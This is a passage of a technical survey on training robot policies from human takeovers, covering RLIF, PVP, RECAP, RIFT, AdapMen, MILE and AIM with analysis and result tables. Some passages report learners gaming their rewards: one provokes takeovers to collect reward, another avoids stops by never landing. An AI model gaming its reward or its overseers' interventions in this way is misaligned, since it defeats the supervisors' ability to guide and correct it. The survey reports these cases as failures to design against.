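Suppose γ = 0.99 and the supervisor takes over 10 steps after a quiet step. The best action in the takeover state is the supervisor's, worth +1, so the equation assigns the quiet step a value of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If no corrected state lies ahead, the equation pulls the value towards 0. With exact learning, steps that led to a takeover would therefore receive higher values than steps that never needed one, which is the reverse of EIL's labels. This ordering is partly reasonable, because the learner can now copy the supervisor once it reaches the corrected state. But it also means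 that a quiet step's value is higher the sooner a takeover follows it.

PVP nevertheless learned much faster than TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in experiments with human supervisors on tasks that included driving in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The direct +1 and −1 labels may account for most of this improvement.

Peng and colleagues first considered a more obvious design that gave a reward of +1 for each of the supervisor's steps. It failed completely because the learner could collect the reward by misbehaving so that the supervisor would always take control. RLIF avoids this problem by giving a reward of −1 for a takeover and no reward for the supervisor's steps.

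Cai and colleagues use steps without intervention more narrowly. Their robot-gated method trains a similar proxy value on both human and learner steps and uses it to decide when to ask for help, but the policy imitates only the human steps.

#### Judging them by results

An algorithm with a task reward does not need to infer what the supervisor's non-intervention meant. HIL-SERL trains a classifier to recognise a completed task from camera images, and gives a reward only for completion. It keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in one replay buffer (a store of past steps) and experience from training in another, and samples equally from both. A step without intervention has a high value if it tends to lead to success. The supervisor's corrections help the learner find successful behaviour, but their timing is not used as a reward signal.

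Robots trained this way for one to two and a half hours reached near-perfect success rates on tasks such as assembling parts of a computer motherboard. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses HIL-SERL as a baseline two years later.

RECAP combines a task reward with a strong assumption about corrections. Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used it to train π∗0.6, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed run ends with a large extra penalty. A separate network learns to predict the remaining return, which in a successful run is minus the number of steps left.

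The advantage of a quiet step then measures progress over the next 50 steps. Suppose the network predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 340. The robot has done 60 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage is +10. If the later prediction is 380, the advantage is −30. RECAP labels the step positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and negative otherwise. The model trains on both kinds, with the label as an extra input, and at deployment it receives the positive label.

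During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues generally set RECAP's threshold so that only about 40% of the steps in the collected runs count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%. RECAP can therefore label a step negative even though a supervisor watched it and saw no reason to step in. The lack of an intervention would also be a poor label because many of the runs had no supervisor watching for mistakes. In each round of training on box assembly, 600 runs were fully autonomous and 360 included human interventions.

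Corrections, however, are always labeled positive, regardless of the network's estimate. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if people always provide good corrections, but concede that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle aspects of behavior such as speed. A clumsy correction that oversteers would get the same positive label as a perfect recovery. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule.

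The results suggest that much of the useful information was in the autonomous steps. Two rounds without human corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by about 50%. In a stricter test, also without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time.

Learning from outcome labels requires some failed runs, however. In the Sirius data, the supervisor rescued every run, so every run succeeded. IQL, which also did poorly with RLIF's rewards, failed to learn useful values from those data, even with extra rewards for takeovers and penalties for the steps before them.

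### The policies that avoid every takeover

Without a task reward, a learner can only try to avoid takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues work out what that leaves undecided. They describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s,a at step 0) + γP(s,a at step 1) + γ²P(s,a at step 2) + …].

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If φ(s,a) is the chance of a takeover when the learner takes action a in state s, the policy's takeover rate is the sum of d(s,a)φ(s,a) over all state-action pairs. The policy's average reward is the same sum with the reward in place of φ.

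Suppose a car has only one state and three actions: driving on (reward 1), standing still (reward 0), and steering into a wall (reward −5). A policy assigns a probability to each action, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always chooses the same action, and every other point is a mixture.

If a supervisor intervenes only when the car steers into the wall, there are no takeovers along the edge of the triangle between always driving and always standing still. A stricter supervisor also intervenes when the car stands still, so only the corner where the car always drives is free of takeovers.

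The same holds for larger problems. If the learner can use any policy, including random ones, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The takeover rate is a linear function of the frequencies, so it is lowest on a face of this solid, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger side. If the learner is restricted to certain kinds of policy, as neural networks are in practice, the achievable frequencies may not form a polytope.

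Pronovost and colleagues define a supervisor's informativeness by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on this face. A smaller difference means more informative takeovers. The difference is 1 for the supervisor who objects only to the wall, because driving earns 1 and standing still earns 0, and it is 0 for the stricter supervisor. The size of the face does not determine informativeness by itself, because the difference is 0 whenever all the takeover-free policies earn the same true reward, however many there are.

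If the difference is at most ε, every policy on the face is within ε of the best one there, and avoiding takeovers is enough. If the face contains at least two points, no method of choosing between them is right for every task. The chosen policy and any other on the face must differ in how often they visit some state-action pair, so a reward or penalty on that pair alone makes the other policy better.

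Measuring informativeness requires the true reward, which the learner does not have. A record with no takeovers looks the same whether the supervisor's standards determined the task completely or hardly at all.

The value-gap rule limits the difference. With an optimal supervisor and margin B, a policy that triggers no takeovers loses at most B per step on this scale, or B/(1 − γ) in total discounted return. Pronovost and colleagues used margins of 1, 3 and 5 in one experiment, a lunar landing game. With γ = 0.99, these margins allow losses of up to 100, 300 and 500 points in discounted return, while a landing counts as successful at a total score of 200. These are worst cases, but they show that a margin that looks small for one step can allow either success or failure over the whole game.

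### Quiet steps that lead to a certain takeover

A step without intervention may not even belong to a takeover-free policy. In the earlier example, the turn into a blocked corridor leads to a crash after twenty rewarded steps. With γ = 0.9, the turn is worth 8.8, so a supervisor with an absolute threshold of 5 allows it, along with the next 13 steps. By then only six rewarded steps remain, worth 4.7 in total, and the supervisor takes over whatever the learner does, because of the turn it allowed earlier.

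Pronovost and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that trigger no takeover from usable actions, which some takeover-free policy can take. The turn triggers no takeover but is not usable. They prove that, if a takeover-free policy exists, the face contains exactly the policies that take only usable actions. Avoiding takeovers thus restricts the original problem to a subset of its actions.

The noiseless value-gap rule has no such traps, because a learner can always avoid a takeover by doing what the supervisor would do. Traps arise when the supervisor decides whether to intervene based on the state itself or the absolute value of an action.

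### Zero reward on what remains

Once RLIF has learned to avoid takeovers, its reward is 0 everywhere, so the choice between the remaining policies depends on an exploration bonus in its training algorithm, RLPD. RLPD builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a small bonus for random behaviour to the reward. This bonus normally matters little next to the task reward, but RLIF has no task reward.

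Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight of the bonus approaches zero, the result is the same as maximum-entropy learning with zero reward on the smaller problem. The one-state car with the lenient supervisor would drive half the time and stand still half the time, since that is the most random mixture of the two permitted actions. A bonus that is too large can raise the takeover rate, because the bonus for extra randomness can then outweigh avoiding a takeover.

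The lunar landing game, in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, shows what this can lead to. In one experiment, a programmed supervisor stopped the run whenever the craft was descending too fast near the ground. The learner trained with RLIF's objective learned to avoid every stop by never approaching the ground, so it never landed. The entropy bonus probably encouraged this, since a craft can fire its engines almost at random without breaking the rule when it is high above the ground, but not when it is about to touch down.

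In another game, a two-legged simulated robot called Half Cheetah has to run as fast as possible. The RLIF learner made it bounce up and down while moving slowly forwards.

The tests used a bare version of RLIF in which the supervisor only stopped the run, without demonstrating a correction, and nothing kept the learner close to the imitation policy it started from. Luo and colleagues' original experiments included the supervisor's actions and recordings of expert policies, which may have supplied much of the missing information about the task. The lander is therefore a fairer test of learning from takeovers alone than of RLIF as its designers ran it.

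### Staying close to a prior policy

Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, draws the missing information from a prior policy π₀, which usually comes from behavioural cloning. The learner maximises the discounted sum of

−φ(s,a) − ω × KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the takeover penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the learner's choice of actions in the current state differs from the prior's, and ω sets how strongly the term penalizes that difference.

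For small ω, the learner gives priority to avoiding takeovers and otherwise follows the prior. In the smaller problem, the reward for an action is now log π₀(a|s) instead of 0, so actions that are more probable under the prior earn more reward.

Suppose the prior for the one-state car assigns probability 0.45 to driving, 0.05 to standing still and 0.5 to steering into the wall. The supervisor takes over only when the car steers into the wall. RIFT removes that action and rescales the other two, which gives driving a probability of 0.9 and standing still 0.1. RLIF gives driving and standing still 0.5 each. RIFT's preference for driving comes from the prior, because the supervisor never expressed a preference between the two remaining actions.

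Non-intervention steps play a similar role in IWR, where they keep the learner close to its earlier behaviour. But RIFT penalises the steps that trigger takeovers, while IWR imitates them.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under a penalty centred on the prior never has a higher takeover rate than the prior, and has a strictly lower one unless the prior's rate is already minimal. They describe this as provable improvement, but the proof covers only the takeover rate. Guaranteeing a better task score would require the prior's preferences to align with that score.

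### How RIFT did in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with their version of RLIF on the lunar lander, Half Cheetah and a two-legged walker. The supervisor was an optimal policy that stopped the run when the value gap exceeded the margin B, and they varied both the margin and the quality of the prior. RLIF did well when the margin was small, because takeovers were then informative, and got worse as the margin grew. RIFT improved on its prior across the range. Its lead over RLIF was largest with large margins and good priors, as the theory predicts.

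Further tests on the lunar lander violated the theory's assumptions. In one, the supervisor stopped the run a fixed number of steps after the gap exceeded the margin. In two others, the supervisor either missed steps that called for a stop or stopped runs needlessly. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Supervisor's error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (delay test) | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
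| Stops 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Stops 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of successful-length runs needlessly | 47% | 92% |
| Stops 98% of them needlessly | 43% | 78% |
| Stops 99% of them needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's rates typically have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so small differences in its column mean little, but the rates clearly collapse at delays of 32 steps or more. By the time the penalty arrives, the learner has taken many harmless actions since the bad one, which makes it hard to identify which action caused it. RIFT has the same problem, but its prior still encodes how to land. RIFT's steadier results therefore partly reflect that the takeovers mattered less, not that it learned more from them.

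Missed stops did RIFT little harm, because missing a fraction p of them only scales the average penalty by 1 − p. Needless stops are worse, since each one ends the run and nothing that would have come later is observed. Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT keeps a statistically significant lead even at extreme levels of this noise, which is true at 98%, but at 99% the two methods are practically equal.

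That last setting is still less noisy than RLIF's takeover model. Over a run of 200 steps, a 99% chance of a needless stop corresponds to about 2.3% per step, while β = 0.95 means 5%. If each intervention were an emergency stop that ended the run, a faultless learner would last about 20 steps on average with this supervisor. The rule is tolerable in RLIF's experiments because the supervisor hands control back and the run continues.

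If the algorithm treats a stop as the true end of the task, with nothing to gain afterwards, the learner avoids stops even when the penalty is 0, and its success rate collapses. RIFT therefore treats a stop as an interruption and still counts the estimated value of the next state.

#### Supervisors with narrow rules

Pronovost and colleagues also tested supervisors that check only for a few dangerous situations. Their simple rules stopped the lander in regions that the optimal policy never entered. Both learners avoided the stops, but only RIFT completed the task. It still crashed on some runs when the rule concerned only horizontal movement, because that rule did not forbid hitting the ground.

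A further test made the limit on vertical speed so strict that it ruled out some or all of the expert's normal descent. RIFT's learner descended more slowly than the expert or the prior ever had, and sometimes circled back to try again after missing its first attempt. A learner that stays close to a prior can evidently still develop new behaviour if ω is small.

The value of ω needs little tuning, since results were near their best across one or two orders of magnitude. The best value was smaller when takeovers were more informative, because less then depended on the prior.

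#### A prior with nothing to add

RIFT depends on the prior containing information that the takeovers lack. With a uniform prior, which assigns every action the same probability, RIFT's objective becomes the same as RLIF's. Pronovost and colleagues also tested a less obvious case, a prior trained from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. Although this prior succeeded in nearly half of its runs, RIFT barely changed the success rate at any value of ω, because all of the prior's information had come from the takeovers.

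A prior policy's success rate is a poor guide to how much it will help. A mediocre policy cloned from human demonstrations may be more useful than an equally successful one that learned only to avoid the supervisor's interventions, because the demonstrations show what the person was trying to achieve.

Pronovost and colleagues simulated all supervision of these learners so that they could set the margin, delay and noise exactly, which is hard to do with human subjects. The experiments support their account of what happens when takeovers are more or less informative, but do not measure how informative human takeovers are.

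## Choosing the margin or fitting it to a supervisor

In most simulations so far, a researcher set the supervisor's margin by hand. Spencer and colleagues varied EIL's threshold, and Pronovost and colleagues varied the margin. Both showed that the value affects what the learner learns, but neither gave a way to choose it in advance.

An engineer who programs a supervisor wants the margin that teaches the learner best, while a researcher who models a person wants the margin, if there is one, that reproduces that person's takeovers. The two margins can differ. For example, a nervous driving instructor may grab the wheel far too early for the pupil to learn much, and an accurate model of that instructor has to reproduce those early takeovers.

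### AdapMen: a margin for teaching

Liu and colleagues address the engineer's problem with a method called AdapMen, short for active adaptive expert involvement. They observe that legendary players often make controversial coaches, so they separate the expert, who knows how to act, from the teacher, a program that gives control to either the expert or the learner at each step. The learner then imitates the expert's actions from the steps where the expert had control.

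The teacher gives control to the expert when the value gap exceeds a threshold p. It measures the gap with Q*, the action values under the expert's policy. To see what p should be, Liu and colleagues split the trained learner's loss into two parts:

loss = (expert − mixture) + (mixture − trained learner).

Each word here stands for the total reward over a run of T steps, where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. In the mixture, the expert and learner share control as the teacher directs.

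The first part is at most pT, because the teacher never lets the learner take an action that loses more than p. This also limits how much value is lost during training, since the mixture drives the car while the learner is still bad.

The second part comes from imperfect imitation. Let ρ be the share of steps at which the expert takes over, and ε the share of those steps that the learner still gets wrong after training. The learner then makes about ρεT mistakes per run, and each can lose up to T. Together,

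loss ≤ pT + ρεT².

(Liu and colleagues write δ for the takeover rate ρ. It has nothing to do with the margin δ in RLIF.)

Suppose T = 100, ε = 0.01, and the learner's value gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02. The bound then depends on p as follows:

| Threshold p | Takeover rate ρ | pT | ρεT² | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 37% | 2 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
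| 0.057 | 5.8% | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.08 | 1.8% | 8 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | Almost 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At p = 0 the expert drives all the time, and the bound is the εT² of behavioural cloning. That bound is uninformative here because no policy can lose more than 100. A very high threshold is also bad, because the expert lets serious mistakes go uncorrected.

Liu and colleagues set the two terms equal, which gives p = ρεT. In the example, p is then about 0.057, somewhat below the best value of 0.08. The resulting bound is at most twice the lowest possible one, because moving p in either direction increases one of the terms.

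The bound is most useful when large gaps are rare. If the average gap is comparable to ε and the tail is no heavier than an exponential distribution's, the right p makes the loss grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T². The bound depends on how often the learner makes bad mistakes, whereas DAgger's guarantee depends on the worst possible mistake. Liu and colleagues plotted the gaps for a driving simulator and six Atari games, at the beginning and end of training, and found that the tails met the condition.

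AdapMen's bound assumes, less plausibly, that training leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged wherever the teacher left it in control. AdapMen trains only on the expert's steps, and Mandlekar and colleagues warned that this can change the learner's behaviour elsewhere. The bound does not cover new mistakes caused by such changes.

#### Adjusting p during training

AdapMen recomputes p each round from the previous round's takeover rate and imitation error. With T = 100, suppose the expert takes over on 20% of steps and the learner still gets 5% of those wrong. Then p = 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1. If the two rates fall to 5% and 2%, p falls to 0.1, so the expert becomes stricter as the learner improves. The adjustment also partly corrects itself, because a threshold that is too low causes more takeovers, which raise the next p.

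Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, made their supervisor more tolerant during training. It takes over when the learner's errors within a time window add up to more than a set amount, so a single critical error can still make it step in immediately.

With continuous actions, a learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so an error rate based on exact matches would be close to 1. AdapMen uses the KL divergence between the two policies instead. The formula for p also assumes that the reward per step is at most 1. If the maximum is 5, p has to be five times as large.

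#### When the expert's values are unknown

AdapMen needs Q* to compute the gap, but an expert who can drive may have no value function to hand over. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap at step t is at most

D × (T − t),

where D is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's choices of action, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the only actions are braking and not braking, and the expert brakes with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.7. Then D = 0.2, and with 50 steps left the gap is at most 10. AdapMen can compare this upper limit with p in place of the gap itself.

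The substitute triggers a takeover wherever the true gap would, but also in many other places. In the braking example, the true gap could be zero if the road is empty. The rule now in effect compares actions, with a tolerance of p/(T − t) that loosens towards the end of the run. It has the weakness described earlier of treating two equally good ways around an obstacle as a serious disagreement.

Both versions also require the expert's action at every step, even when the learner keeps control. A program can easily provide this, but a person would have to act without a break.

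#### Results

In the driving simulator, MetaDrive, a trained policy played the expert, and Liu and colleagues took Q* from one of the networks that had trained it. They also tested a Q-function learned from only five recorded runs of the expert. The average returns over five training runs were:

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AdapMen, expert's own Q-function | 496.6 | 13.0 |
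| AdapMen, Q-function learned from five runs | 396.7 | 17.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | 376.2 | 4.8 |
| DAgger | 366.2 | 7.1 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 197.1 | 3.7 |

With a learned Q-function, AdapMen's lead over behavior cloning shrinks from 120 points to about 20, so most of the advantage depended on a good Q-function, although Liu and colleagues describe the loss as small. The version that compares policies instead of values did about as well as the original, which suggests that action differences were a good enough substitute for value differences in this simulator.

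AdapMen did best in five of the six Atari games. In Q*bert it was the only method that learned anything from the expert.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the trained driver with a person. All the methods got worse, with behavioral cloning getting worse by 75%. AdapMen did best. HG-DAgger, in which the person decided when to take over, did only slightly better than cloning and used more of the person's actions than AdapMen did. Liu and colleagues conclude that people's teaching strategies are unreliable and that an objective criterion is important.

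That conclusion rests on very little human evidence, but it makes clear that AdapMen's threshold is meant to prescribe when an expert should step in. If the person in the experiment had already been following the threshold, letting the program decide when to intervene would have made little difference. So neither AdapMen's success nor the proof is evidence that people compare value gaps with a margin.

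### MILE: a curve in place of a margin

*MILE*, by Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık, tries to describe the human supervisor. Unlike the earlier rules, it assumes the supervisor must decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action, because a robot that acts several times a second cannot wait for approval of each one. The decision therefore depends on the supervisor's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the robot will act.

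Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar is likely to intervene, but less so if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. If a is the action the supervisor would take, the chance of a takeover is

P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a′) − c).

The average is over the actions a′ that the supervisor expects from the robot. The constant c is the burden of stepping in, such as the effort of picking up a controller. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. The use of Φ makes this a probit model.

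The formula is the value-gap rule with some noise in the supervisor's judgement. Suppose the supervisor adds a random error to the gap at each step and takes over if the result exceeds c. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of a takeover is Φ((gap − c)/σ). With a margin of 1, the different rules give:

| Value gap | Hard margin | RLIF, β = 0.95 | Probit, σ = 1 | Probit, σ = 0.25 |
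|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 5% | 46% | 34% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 95% | 54% | 66% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Under RLIF's rule, a gap just above the margin and a much larger one are equally likely to trigger a takeover. With the probit curve, the supervisor decides more consistently the further the gap is from the margin, which seems closer to how a person behaves. As σ shrinks, the curve approaches the hard margin.

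#### Replacing values with probabilities

The supervisor's values are unknown, and the method has no reward from which to learn them. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that the supervisor is a noisy expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). A difference in value is then a difference in log-probability:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s),

where π_h is the supervisor's policy. If the supervisor picks one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.1, the value gap between them is ln 8, or about 2.1.

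The takeover probability now depends only on two policies, the supervisor's own and the one the supervisor expects the robot to follow. *MILE* represents each with a neural network. The first network is also the robot's policy after training, since the robot is meant to learn to act like the supervisor. The second, the mental model, is not used after training.

#### How quiet steps count

Training adjusts both networks to maximize the probability of the recorded takeovers and non-interventions. At a step where the model gives a takeover probability of P, the loss is −ln P if the supervisor took over and −ln(1 − P) if not. With continuous actions, a second loss trains the policy to reproduce the supervisor's corrections. The two losses have equal weight, and only the first affects the mental model.

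In the earlier example of the car near a wall, with c = 1 and σ = 1, the policy network currently assigns a probability of 0.9 to steering away and 0.1 to holding course, and the mental model predicts that the car will hold course. A supervisor who would steer away sees a gap of ln 9, or 2.2, and takes over with probability Φ(1.2), or 88%. A supervisor who would hold course sees no gap and takes over with probability 16%. The average probability of a takeover is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 81%.

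If the supervisor does take over, the loss is only 0.21. If not, it is 1.67, and training has to change something:

| Policy: steer away / hold course | Supervisor expects the car to | Takeover probability | Loss on a quiet step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Hold course | 81% | 1.67 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | Hold course | 23% | 0.26 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Steer away | 14% | 0.15 |

One explanation for the quiet step, in the middle row, is that holding course is nearly as good as steering away. Another, in the last row, is that the supervisor trusted the car to steer away, which leaves the policy unchanged. Only the first explanation teaches the robot to hold course more often, and a single quiet step isn't enough to decide between the two. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the mental model a sensible starting point by first training it on recordings of the robot's initial policy, which the supervisor also watches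 before the experiment begins.

This uses non-intervention much more flexibly than EIL's "good enough" label does. However, the takeover probability does not include the robot's actual action. If a robot that has always steered away suddenly holds course, the probability reflects this only once the state has changed.

The published formula for discrete actions is also slightly inconsistent with the model's assumptions. It multiplies the chance that the supervisor prefers an action by the overall chance of a takeover, as if the two were independent. In the example, the formula gives an 8% chance that the supervisor takes over and holds course. The assumptions imply less than 2%, because a supervisor who wants to hold course has little reason to take over.

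#### The cost and the noise

Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and σ in *MILE* by hand for each task, rather than learning them from the supervisor, because log-probabilities vary in scale between policies. The last column below shows the resulting chance of a takeover when the supervisor expects the robot's action to be exactly as good as their own.

| Task | c | σ | Takeover chance at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
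| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Inserting a peg | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Inserting a block with a real arm | 70 | 100 | 24% |

On the real arm, if each step were an independent draw, this supervisor would interrupt a robot whose value gap is zero within ten steps 94% of the time, which no sensible person would do. The settings make the takeover probabilities change smoothly, which helps the networks train, and in simulation c also served to keep takeovers below 30% of the steps. c = 70 does not measure how much effort it took a person to pick up the controller.

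#### Results in simulation and on a robot

The simulated supervisors decided when to take over using *MILE*'s takeover model. A skilled policy acted as the supervisor, and a clone of the robot's initial policy served as the supervisor's mental model of the robot. These conditions favour *MILE*, much as a supervisor with a fixed scoring function favoured EIL. After one round of training on a handful of runs, *MILE* had the highest success rate or tied for it on all four simulated tasks. It tied with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the lunar lander, and with RLIF on peg insertion.

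With 20 rounds of one run each on the drawer and peg tasks, *MILE* matched the skilled policy's success rate within 10 rounds and then surpassed it. The other methods mostly fell short. RLIF may have had too little data, since it relies on reinforcement learning and normally starts with expert demonstrations. On the drawer task, *MILE* without demonstrations beat RLIF with five. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius became competitive when they also had demonstrations, but levelled off near the skilled policy's success rate.

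In the real-robot test, a person with a game controller supervised an arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The initial policy, trained on 120 human-collected runs, could not complete the task. *MILE* reached 80% success after four rounds totaling 12 supervised runs, while the imitation methods struggled to improve. This is good evidence that *MILE* works with a real person's takeovers, though RLIF's robot experiments showed that a method can work without describing the person correctly.

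#### Did it predict real takeovers?

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this directly. Ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same arm. They first watched three runs of the initial policy and could then take over whenever they liked. In one experiment, each person supervised five runs before the robot was retrained. In the other, each person supervised two runs in each of five rounds and saw the updated policy after every round.

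The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained to classify them from the data of earlier rounds, and better than always predicting that the person would not take over. Always predicting no takeover would be right about 60 to 70% of the time, because the participants took over on about 30 to 40% of steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık show the scores only in a chart.

The comparison with the neural network is more interesting because it suggests that the model's structure helps when data are scarce. But neither alternative offered a different explanation of why people intervene. The study did not test a hard margin, an absolute threshold, the distance between actions or the robot's recent progress. Much of the improvement could have come from something other than the value gap, such as the preference for particular actions that the policy network learns from the corrections.

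Participants mostly rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate, which Korkmaz and Bıyık also cite as a sign that the model mirrors real interventions. But these ratings concern how well the robot learned, and participants had no way to judge whether the algorithm's takeover probabilities were right.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) write in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that *MILE* does not evaluate whether its model reflects how people decide. That is a fair comment on the mechanism, but it overlooks the prediction test. Teegavarapu and colleagues also discuss the probit model, but the value-based rule they score against recorded takeovers is a threshold like RLIF's.

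Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two limits. The model assumes that people know how the robot will behave, and it estimates takeovers from the current state alone, which in the robot-arm simulations included the previous three time steps. But a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress-based model addresses the second limit.

### AIM: asking where a person would have stepped in

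With a model that predicts when the supervisor would take over, a robot could also work unwatched and call for help only at those moments. Cai and colleagues pursue this idea with the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM).

AIM starts with two runs under human-gated control and uses the corrections to train a proxy value, a score for how much an action seems to need a takeover. Unlike with the action values elsewhere, a higher score is worse. In every state where the expert has acted, the expert's action gets a target of −1. The action that the learner would now take there gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set distance.

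AIM keeps recomputing the learner's action, so once the learner has learned to copy the expert in a state, the +1 disappears and the score falls. A measure of uncertainty may instead fall in a familiar state where the learner is still wrong, or stay high in one where the learner already does well.

AIM also passes scores back to earlier steps with the same reward-free Bellman equation as PVP, so the robot can ask for help before it is in trouble. As published, however, the equation passes back the highest score of any action in the next state. A higher score means a greater need for correction, so this score belongs to the action most in need of correction, even if the robot would not choose it. If the scores were learned exactly, they could therefore be high because of mistakes the robot no longer makes.

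#### Two thresholds

AIM uses one threshold to decide when to call the expert. It computes the proxy value of the action the learner would now take in each state stored from the learner's own driving, and sets the threshold so that 5% of these values lie above it. AIM repeats this calculation throughout training, so if the values drop as the learner improves, the threshold drops too.

The drawback of a relative threshold is that about 5% of the stored states exceed it however good the learner becomes. Requests can still become rarer if the learner's new states look safer than its stored ones, but the threshold does not guarantee this.

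The other threshold determines when control returns to the learner. After each expert action, AIM compares it with what the learner would have done, and returns control if the squared distance between the two is within a limit. This limit is the learner's average squared distance from the expert on the stored corrections. In the published procedure, AIM computes it once, after the two initial runs, and afterwards updates only the threshold for calling the expert. With discrete actions, control returns when the two actions are identical.

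#### Results in MetaDrive and MiniGrid

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive, with separate sets of 50 maps for training and testing, and in MiniGrid, where the learner must navigate a series of rooms and doors. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time, counting time spent watching for human-gated methods but only the steps where the expert acts for robot-gated ones. ThriftyDAgger, which appears below, is a robot-gated method that asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states.

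| Method | Who calls for a takeover | Success in MetaDrive | Success in MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | – | 84% | 78% |
| AIM | Robot | 82% | 63% |
| PVP | Expert | 62% | 34% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% | 20% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 58% | 42% |
| Behavioural cloning | – | 33% | 1% |

AIM nearly matched the expert in MetaDrive. In MiniGrid it used only about 400 of the expert's actions, while the other two robot-gated methods used all 2,000.

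The comparison with the human-gated methods is less direct. Because watching counts against the budget, HG-DAgger and PVP stopped after 2,000 total steps, while AIM's learner had 7,700 in MetaDrive and 4,400 in MiniGrid. Counting this way is reasonable if the expert's attention is the scarce resource, but the result does not show that AIM picks better moments for intervention than an expert who watches. ThriftyDAgger had even more driving steps (9,500) and did much worse, so AIM clearly picked better moments than the other robot-gated methods.

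Both parts of the proxy value seem necessary. Success in MetaDrive fell to 57% without the Bellman equation, and to 61% when Cai and colleagues used the +1 and −1 as rewards instead of as direct targets for the proxy value.

#### Does AIM recover the human criterion?

Cai and colleagues write that AIM can recover "the humans' underlying intervention criterion", but the experts in these experiments were neural networks, and the paper lists the lack of experiments with real humans as a limitation. In the two initial runs, the simulated expert intervened whenever its action was too far from the learner's. The criterion AIM could recover was therefore a distance between actions, the same distance that its training targets use.

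The other evidence concerns the effects of the takeovers. Cai and colleagues measured how often the learner's action still deviated from the expert's in states where the expert braked or turned sharply. After 5,000 steps, AIM's learner deviated about as rarely as PVP's. They also trained new policies from scratch on the expert actions collected by each method, and AIM's data was about as useful as PVP's. These results are good signs that AIM's requests for help come at informative moments. But two methods can collect equally useful data at different moments, and the tests do not measure how often AIM's requests coincide with the moments when a person would take over.

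On a small test track, after 2,000 steps, AIM triggered requests for help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock. After 3,000 steps it no longer triggered them at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it triggered none, while ThriftyDAgger still did. A human instructor might well behave like AIM here, but nobody compared them.

Another recent learned trigger, *UniIntervene* (2026), assumes a different criterion and steps in when a robot's progress has stalled for some time.

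### Takeovers do not fix the unit

Even a perfect record of a person's takeovers would leave the margin partly undetermined. If the supervisor follows a hard margin, multiplying every value and the margin by the same positive number changes no decisions, because the value gaps scale by the same factor. For example, a supervisor who sees values of 10 and 7 with a margin of 1 behaves exactly like one who sees values of 1,000 and 700 with a margin of 100.

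With a hard margin, the shape of the value function is uncertain too. Consider three actions and two supervisors, both with a margin of 1:

| Learner's action | Gap for supervisor A | Gap for supervisor B | Takeover by both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts slightly | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Clips a cone | 2 | 4 | Yes |
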